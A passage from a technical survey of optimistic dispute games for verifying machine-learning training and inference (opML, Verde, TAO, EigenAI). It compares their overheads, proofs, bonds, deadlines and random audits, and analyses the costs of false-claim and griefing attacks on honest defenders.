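A dishonest proposer might also change the result while staying within the tolerance. The researchers tried this by slightly altering the outputs of many operators. They never succeeded under the measured tolerances, but under the looser rounding limit they succeeded in up to 2.4% of attempts on Qwen3-8B. The system therefore relies on the committee, which needs an honest majority, to catch subtle manipulation.

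Small differences can also change which token a model selects, so that two honest runs produce different text. Yao and colleagues propose a fixed rule for choosing between tokens with nearly equal scores. But the tokens could still be close enough for the rule to apply in one run but not in the other.

### What has been measured

| | opML | Verde | TAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and hardware | LLaMA with 7 billion weights, PC with 32 GB of memory | DistilBERT and two Llama models, T4 and A100 GPUs | Four models with up to 8 billion weights, four types of GPU |
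| Overhead in normal operation | Not measured | 58% to 374%, plus at least one more trainer | 0.3% (Qwen3-8B) |
| Rounds | Grow with the logarithm of the computation's length, not measured | Three for 8,000 steps with 20 checkpoints per level, then one for the operators (calculated) | 11 to 13 |
| Re-execution by one party | Not measured | 5.3% of the training run with 20 checkpoints per level, 1% with 100 (calculated) | 39% to 124% of a forward pass |
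| Data sent | Not measured | Hashes and, if necessary, one operator's inputs, not measured | Not measured |
| Referee's cost | One instruction and a validity proof, not measured | One operator, about 1% of the resources for running the model (estimated) | About 2 million gas, with no separate figure for the committee or the final proof |

TAO's overhead of 0.3% comes from settings that make a GPU's results more repeatable. It's much lower than RepOps's because TAO still uses the manufacturers' fast operators.

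The re-execution percentages for TAO and Verde are not directly comparable, because TAO's is a share of one forward pass, which takes a GPU very little time, and Verde's is a share of an entire training run. If that run took a month, 5.3% of it is more than a day and a half.

In *EigenAI*, every member of a committee reruns the entire request, and the committee compares the outputs without narrowing the dispute first. This is simple and practical for a short answer but would take a great deal of computation for training. The majority determines the result, so one honest member is not enough.

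### Proofs compared with re-execution

A validity proof would let everyone else check the result without rerunning the computation, but producing one for a neural network takes far more computation than running the network. Anchuri and colleagues put the usual overhead at a factor of 1,000 or more, and Arun and colleagues at 10,000 or more.

Proving a machine learning computation has become much faster. Conway and colleagues cite about 80 minutes to prove a single run of a model with 1 million weights. Anchuri and colleagues cite about 15 minutes for models with up to 13 billion weights, using a system called zkLLM. The hardware may differ, so the comparison is inexact. According to Yao and colleagues, proving a large language model can take up to 1 TB of memory.

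Most of these systems replace floating-point numbers with simpler ones, so the result they prove can differ from the ordinary model's output. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) still describes proof software for language models as early-stage infrastructure that can't simply replace ordinary high-volume use, and lists cutting proving time by orders of magnitude as an open research problem.

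Training takes even longer to prove. Arun and colleagues cite a proving time of about 15 minutes for one training step of a model with 125 million weights. At that speed, proving 8,000 steps one after another would take 83 days, and the Llama model in the Verde example is 64 times larger. A full proof can cap the defender's costs in a rollup dispute, but for a neural network the cap would be much higher relative to the cost of the computation.

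Proofs can still shorten the end of a dispute. Conway and colleagues suggest proving a block of m instructions at once, which saves log₂ m rounds. They believe that doing this and posting several intermediate states per round could make confirmation almost instant. But a result still wouldn't be final until its challenge period ended.

Anchuri and colleagues also propose a check that needs much less computation, for use without a dispute. The provider commits to the output of every neuron and then reveals the numbers along a few randomly chosen paths through the network. This takes milliseconds and is good at detecting a provider that has substituted a different model. It gives weaker protection against a provider that invents the intermediate numbers, and Allen and colleagues describe full security against such a provider as an open problem.

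### Deadlines, deposits and more than two parties

In opML, the submitter and everyone who checks its result must put up a stake, and a party that doesn't answer in time is penalized. Conway and colleagues assume that nobody can censor the parties' moves. They don't specify the size of the stake or the length of the challenge period, which *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) gives as typically seven days.

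One honest verifier is enough to reject a false result in opML, but dishonest verifiers can start one dispute after another. With m verifiers, of whom only one is honest, confirming a true result can take up to

Tₑ + (m − 1) × T_d,

where Tₑ is the time needed to run the program and T_d is the maximum length of a dispute. If ten dishonest verifiers each prolonged a dispute for two weeks, the delay would reach 20 weeks, as in Arbitrum's old protocol.

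opML also tries to make sure that somebody checks the results. It selects verifiers at random and penalises those who can't show that they have computed the answer. Checking pays if the probability of selection times the penalty exceeds the cost of computing the answer. For an answer that costs $0.001 to compute, Conway and colleagues suggest a probability of 0.1% and a penalty of $1. This adds about $0.002 per request for each verifier, twice the cost of the answer. (Their numbers only just reach the break-even point, so the penalty would have to be slightly larger.)

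Verde assumes a neutral referee and trainers who answer promptly, and it sets no deadlines or deposits. Arun and colleagues suggest BoLD as a possible model for rewards. They describe the protocol for two trainers and propose repeated disputes or a tournament for larger groups. If all the trainers are dishonest, the referee accepts a false result.

They also suggest treating trainers with the same final output as a single trainer. This could bring back the problem of deliberate losses, because the hash of the final checkpoint doesn't commit a trainer to earlier checkpoints.

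In TAO, the proposer and the challenger both put up deposits, and the loser forfeits money. If challenges and random audits cover 5% of results, the penalty must be more than about 20 times what a proposer saves by cheating. It must also be large enough to reimburse a successful challenger, which could require a larger penalty when gas costs thousands of times as much as the computation.

If the committee members in a random audit find the proposer guilty, they split part of the proposer's penalty. Otherwise, they receive a fee from the user. If their share of the penalty is larger than the fee, they earn more by convicting an honest proposer than by clearing one. Yao and colleagues rely on the honest majority to prevent this, and only the proposer is dishonest in their attack tests.

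TAO sets a separate deadline for each round but doesn't state how long it is, and its measurements ignore network delays. If each of the 13 rounds for Qwen3-8B required a move from both sides, and each move were allowed a week to protect against censorship, a dispute could last half a year. A chess clock would avoid this, but it would also have to allow time for the computation. In the Verde example, a trainer with a month-long run would need more than a day and a half for its reruns, even if every message arrived immediately.

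## How attacks scale when every move requires heavy computation

A defender in a rollup dispute spends money mainly on bonds and gas, but a defender in a dispute over a training run may have to rent a computer cluster before it can make its next move. The adversary can reply with invented hashes. *Fraud Proofs Are Broken* describes this kind of attack on a rollup defender's machines, but assumes a laptop is enough to answer a false claim.

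No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to test such an attack on a live machine learning system. Yao and colleagues, for instance, measured single disputes on an Ethereum test network. The example below is therefore hypothetical and uses round numbers to show how the costs grow.

### A hundred false claims about one training run

Suppose a training run costs $1 million. It has 1,000 segments, each of which takes a cluster one hour and costs $1,000. The defender has saved a checkpoint after every segment. The adversary posts 100 false claims, each with its first error in a different segment.

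To place its first error in segment 700, the adversary needs the true hashes for the 699 segments before it. It can copy them if the defender has published its list, or run the job honestly once and reuse the hashes in all 100 claims. Everything after the error can be random numbers. When the dispute reaches segment 700 and the players need finer hashes, the adversary can invent those in seconds too. (An adversary that knows none of the true hashes can only post claims that go wrong in the first segment, and one rerun of that segment answers them all.)

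The defender has no saved hashes for the states inside a segment. To compute them, it has to load the checkpoint before the disputed segment and rerun that hour of computation. Narrowing the dispute further takes shorter reruns, which add about 5% if the defender saves 20 states at each level. Without counting those shorter reruns, the defender needs 100 cluster-hours to answer all 100 claims, which costs $100,000.

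The protocol's schedule determines how quickly the defender must do this work and whether it must do all of it. If the defender faces the false claims one after another, which is one of the options Arun and colleagues suggest for Verde, it needs only one cluster, but every claim adds delay. If each false claimant can stall for 24 hours, 100 of them delay the result by more than three months. If each can stall for a week, the delay is almost two years.

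If the defender has to answer all the claims within the same 24 hours, it needs at least five clusters, each rerunning 20 segments, to complete the 100 cluster-hours of work in time. The total cost is still $100,000 if the defender can rent by the hour, but it can lose despite having enough money if it can't find five suitable clusters on the same day.

In a pairwise tournament, the number of claims falls from 101 to 51, 26, 13, 7, 4, 2 and finally 1. The defender plays one match in each of the seven rounds and reruns only seven segments, because the other false claims eliminate one another.

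| Schedule | Segments rerun | Computing cost | Clusters needed | Delay with 24 hours per dispute or round | Delay with a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 100 | $100,000 | 1 | 100 days | 100 weeks |
| All at once | 100 | $100,000 | 5 for 24 hours, 1 for a week | 1 day | 1 week |
| Pairwise tournament | 7 | $7,000 | 1 | 7 days | 7 weeks |

The table leaves out censorship and any tournaments between finer commitments.

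In Dave's recommended groups of four, the defender may have to play three matches at once. A defender with a single cluster would then need three hours per round for reruns, but Nehab and colleagues allow each player only one hour for all its moves. Raising that allowance to four hours would lengthen each round of their faster variant from 10 hours to 16. A dispute with 101 claims would take between 29 and 36 rounds, based on their conjectured counts for 16 and 256 claims, so it would last about 19 to 24 days instead of 12 to 15.

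### A ceiling on the defender's computing

The defender needs only states from the true run, which are the same whatever the adversary claims. Once it has rerun segment 700 and kept the finer hashes, it can use them against every claim that goes wrong in that segment. Even 10,000 false claims can't make it rerun more than 1,000 segments. Its computing should therefore cost no more than about one extra run, or $1 million, provided it records every state it may need when it first reruns each segment.

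A rerun settles less than the full validity proof behind Shoup's similar ceiling for rollups, because it only gives the defender the right answers and the defender still has to make the moves. In separate matches, the defender's gas costs keep growing with the number of false claims. In BoLD, the defender bisects each true node only once, so it needs about 1,000 bisections to reach all the segments and at most 1,000 finer commitments directly below them, each with its own bond. Reruns still provide the more realistic ceiling, because proving the whole training run at a thousandfold overhead would cost about $1 billion.

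If the defender saves storage by keeping fewer checkpoints, an adversary needs fewer false claims to make it repeat the whole training run. For a model with 8 billion weights, a checkpoint with the optimizer state takes about 96 GB, so 1,000 checkpoints take about 96 TB. If the defender keeps only every tenth checkpoint, it may have to rerun ten segments to reach the end of a disputed one. An adversary can then make it repeat the whole run with 100 false claims, each disputing the last segment in a group of ten.

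Finer commitments can increase the maximum work an adversary can force on the defender. Recording every state and operator during the first rerun takes a lot of hashing and storage, so the defender may prefer to narrow the dispute in levels. An adversary that makes enough false claims at every level can then force up to one full rerun per level. The referee may also need the actual numbers that go into an operator, and if the defender has kept only a hash of them, it has to recreate them.

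The ceiling also doesn't give the defender more time. If 1,000 false claims cover all the segments and the deadline is 24 hours, the defender needs 42 clusters to finish in time. A defender with $1 million but only ten available clusters can finish 240 segments by the deadline, and may lose even though its claim is correct.

### False results spread over separate jobs

Defenders can reuse a rerun only when the false claims concern the same computation. An inference provider handles many unrelated requests, and rerunning one doesn't help check another. The following table compares the training run with separate jobs that each cost $1,000 to rerun.

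| False claims | Defender's computing, one training run | Defender's computing, separate jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 1,000 | $1 million | $1 million |
| 10,000 | $1 million | $10 million |
| 100,000 | $1 million | $100 million |

An adversary who makes 10,000 false claims, each with a $1,000 bond, forfeits $10 million. The resource ratio for computation alone is 10 for the training run and 1 for separate jobs.

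Checkers also have to find the false results. In a dispute over one run, they can tell something is wrong because the claims conflict, but a false answer to an isolated request may have no conflicting claim. If one result in ten is false, checkers rerun ten jobs for every false one they find, and the ratio falls to 0.1.

The penalty can be smaller still if a provider puts up one stake for everything it does. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) estimates that a provider may answer between 10,000 and 1 million queries before it leaves. A $100,000 stake behind 10,000 answers amounts to $10 each, so the usual rule that the expected penalty should exceed the gain from cheating makes sense for a single answer but may not deter cheating across many. The paper proposes challenges that depend on a provider's history, penalties weighted by reputation and a stake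 that vests over time. Its guarantee covers providers that cheat at a constant rate and care enough about future income, but it doesn't clearly cover one that behaves well for months, then posts thousands of false results and disappears.

Random audits avoid having to check everything. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, propose a market in which each payment stays locked for a period such as a week. A random draw after delivery decides which jobs an auditor reruns, and a worker caught cheating loses all its locked earnings. Cheating doesn't pay if

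p × d × (B + E) ≥ g,

where p is the probability of an audit, d the probability that the audit catches a false result, B the worker's bond, E its locked earnings and g the gain from cheating. A busy worker has more money locked, so each of its jobs needs a smaller chance of an audit. With a detection rate of 90% and a safety factor of two, one rerun every three days per worker is enough, however many jobs it does. New workers have little to lose, so they need closer attention. Each uses up about 16 to 26 reruns before its locked earnings reach their normal level.

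These rules remove the profit from cheating, but an adversary may only want to waste the market's computing power. A new worker's first job always gets an audit, and the required bond is just 11% of one payment. If the payment is $1 and the worker submits nonsense, it has a 90% chance of losing its $0.11 bond and a 10% chance of keeping the dollar. On average it breaks even, ignoring the cost of passing the market's admission tests. Each new identity therefore forces the market to rerun a job at almost no cost to the adversary. A larger bond would fix this but would discourage the owners with no capital whom Lin and Zhang want to attract.

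The auditors must also rarely mistake honest work for cheating. If honest workers accept losing at most 1% of their income to these mistakes, audits that catch 90% of cheating can wrongly flag no more than 0.9% of honest jobs. Locking earnings for longer doesn't relax this limit, because a wrongly flagged worker then loses more too. TAO, which raised no false alarms in its tests, would meet the limit if real use gave similar results.

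Lin and Zhang describe a live early version of their market, but their security figures come from a simplified model. They designed the market for small jobs that fit on one consumer GPU. Random audits offer much less protection for a single $1 million training run, since the trainer may have no other earnings at risk and needs to escape detection only once.

### How costly reruns affect bonds

Shoup's square-root rule sets the best bond at √(TP), where T is the adversary's budget and P is the path cost. For a budget of $10 million, the rule gives the following figures for two path costs.

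| Path cost | Best bond | False claims the adversary can post | Money the defender needs | Resource ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10,000 | 1,000 | $20,000 | 500 |
| $1,000 | $100,000 | 100 | $200,000 | 50 |

When each false claim costs 100 times as much to defeat, the best bond becomes ten times as large and the resource ratio falls to a tenth of its previous value. At a path cost of $1,000, the adversary can afford exactly the 100 false claims in the example.

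The rule leaves out the ceiling on reruns, which matters only if the bond is low. With a bond below $10,000, the adversary can post more than 1,000 claims about the training run, but claims beyond the first 1,000 don't require rerunning any more segments.

A $100,000 bond may be reasonable for a $1 million training run, but it makes little sense for a job that costs $1,000 to compute. A provider waiting for confirmation of 50 such jobs would have $5 million locked up in bonds.

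Bonds can start lower if they rise with each claim. If the first claim about a run requires $1,000, the second $2,000 and so on, 100 false claims cost about $5 million. An adversary can avoid the increase by spreading its false results over separate jobs, because each job starts again at the lowest bond. The contract could count claims across all jobs, but the adversary's many claims would then raise the bonds of honest providers too.

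### Leaving time to compute

The clocks must include time for censorship, ordinary moves and reruns. If seven days are allowed for censorship and two hours for moves, a defender in the example that has to answer all the false claims at once needs the following allowances.

| Segments to rerun | Clusters | Time for reruns | Minimum clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 20 hours | 7.9 days |
| 100 | 1 | 100 hours | 11.3 days |
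| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 hours | 48.8 days |

An adversary that makes up its answers doesn't need this computing time, but a longer clock gives it more time to stall or censor. Under BoLD's formula, a dispute with 100 hours of reruns could last up to 22.5 days, compared with about 14 days without reruns.

A contract could instead extend the clock only when a player must submit finer hashes. The OP Stack already does something similar when a dispute moves from blocks to machine instructions. This wouldn't delay undisputed results, though false claimants would also get the extra time.

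People need time to discover a false result before they can dispute it. Someone who starts checking the training run after it ends needs 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, on an identical cluster. Each segment of the run starts from the weights the previous segment produced, so extra clusters help only if the trainer publishes its checkpoints. Six clusters could then check different segments at the same time and finish in just under a week.

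Slow hardware puts an honest defender at a further disadvantage. At $2 per GPU-hour, $1,000 rents 500 GPUs for an hour. A defender with only one of those GPUs would need at least 500 hours, or about three weeks, to rerun a single segment, even if it had enough memory. The defender would miss a 24-hour deadline despite having the correct claim.

Exact reproducibility doesn't remove this problem. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 1.6 billion weights that Gensyn trained on a cluster, whereas its earlier work on Verde supported only one GPU per trainer. Anyone can replay any training step on one ordinary machine and get exactly the same result, whether the machine has an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple chip or only a CPU. Replaying the entire run on a single machine is still infeasible, so the project relies on many people each checking a few steps. In a dispute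 game, the deadline would determine how large a machine the one honest participant needs.

### Needless challenges against honest providers

An adversary can also harm a provider by challenging a correct result. In TAO, the contract freezes the provider's collateral during a challenge, and a provider that misses a deadline loses the dispute. A malicious challenger can skip its own reruns and choose an operator at random, losing only its deposit and gas.

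Yao and colleagues require that challenging a correct result be unprofitable. This would be true even without a deposit, because the challenger earns nothing. Their formula for an honest provider's income leaves out the cost of responding to challenges and of having collateral frozen. A deposit meant to prevent griefing has to cover these costs.

In the training example, a needless challenge makes the provider spend $1,000 on a rerun. If it also delays the $1 million payment by a week, the provider loses about $960 more at 5% a year. The challenger's deposit should therefore be at least $2,000 plus gas, and the provider should receive compensation from it. These figures apply only if the provider still has its checkpoints, since without them it might have to repeat the whole run to respond. The market's rules would therefore have to specify how long providers must keep checkpoints.

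Committees can multiply the harm, since a full challenge in *EigenAI* with 20 verifiers requires 20 reruns. Challengers and verifiers are paid from the provider's forfeited stake, so they receive nothing if the provider was honest. The system also has "light audits", in which a few randomly chosen verifiers repeat a request but can't impose a penalty. Requiring a failed light audit before a full challenge would reduce the computation wasted on needless challenges, but a small group might contain enough dishonest verifiers to protect a false result.

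Some needless challenges will be honest mistakes, because TAO's tolerances may not cover new GPUs or software. Yao and colleagues suggest allowing only approved configurations and updating the tolerances after a dispute reveals a harmless difference.

A challenger's deposit discourages people who aren't certain. If a challenger believes that a result is false with probability q, *A Protocol for Trustless Verification Under Uncertainty* (2025) puts the expected cost of the deposit at

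(1 − q) × deposit.

A challenger that is 90% sure of being right loses an average of $200 with a $2,000 deposit, but $10,000 with a $100,000 deposit. If the arithmetic is exactly reproducible, a challenger that has rerun the computation can be almost certain, so it can expect to lose little even with a large deposit, provided it can raise the money.

### Making the defence cheaper

Saving checkpoints more often reduces the cost of answering each claim. If the defender saves one every six minutes instead of every hour, a rerun costs $100, and answering 100 false claims costs $10,000. Against a $10 million adversary, the best resource ratio rises from 50 to about 158. The checkpoints for a model with 8 billion weights would take 960 TB, and the ceiling of one full rerun would stay the same. To let someone with a single GPU answer one claim within 24 hours, the trainer would need to save a checkpoint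 about every three minutes, which would take roughly 2 PB in total.

Prepaid computation would help a defender who can't raise $100,000 before the dispute ends. Under Nehab and colleagues' proposal to pay for moves from locked bonds, each false claim could include $1,000 for a rerun. But the contract can't immediately check whether a finer commitment is true, so an adversary could submit invented hashes and collect the money without doing the rerun. Requiring an equal deposit from whoever receives the payment would prevent this, but the defender would again need the money in advance.

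Pooling can save much more because the members can divide the work. If N challengers compete for one reward and a random draw picks the winner, each breaks even on average in the model of *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols* only if the reward is at least

N × cost of checking + cost of the dispute.

If ten challengers each repeat the $1 million run, the reward must exceed $10 million. A pool that divides the 1,000 segments among its members counts as one challenger in the model and needs a reward of only about $1 million.

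Pool members may claim to have checked segments when they haven't. Anyone can test a reported error with a $1,000 rerun, but a false report that everything is fine may go unnoticed. If 40% of a large pool's members are dishonest and three randomly chosen members check each segment, all three will be dishonest for about 6% of segments. Using five checkers per segment reduces this to about 1% but raises the total cost to $5 million.

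A limit on open disputes would keep the defender's computers from facing too many reruns at once. With at most five open disputes about a run, one cluster could do the reruns in five hours. But an adversary could reach the limit with sham disputes between its own identities and keep honest challengers waiting, as in Arbitrum's old protocol. A tournament avoids this queue because it pairs all the claims in each round.

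For separate jobs, the contract could limit each provider's unconfirmed results to the number its stake covers. At $1,000 per result, a $100,000 stake would cover 100. An adversary would then need more money for a larger flood, but honest providers would also need more to expand. Longer clocks raise the required stake. A provider that finishes 20 jobs a day needs $140,000 if results take a week to confirm, and about $225,000 if they take 11.3 days.
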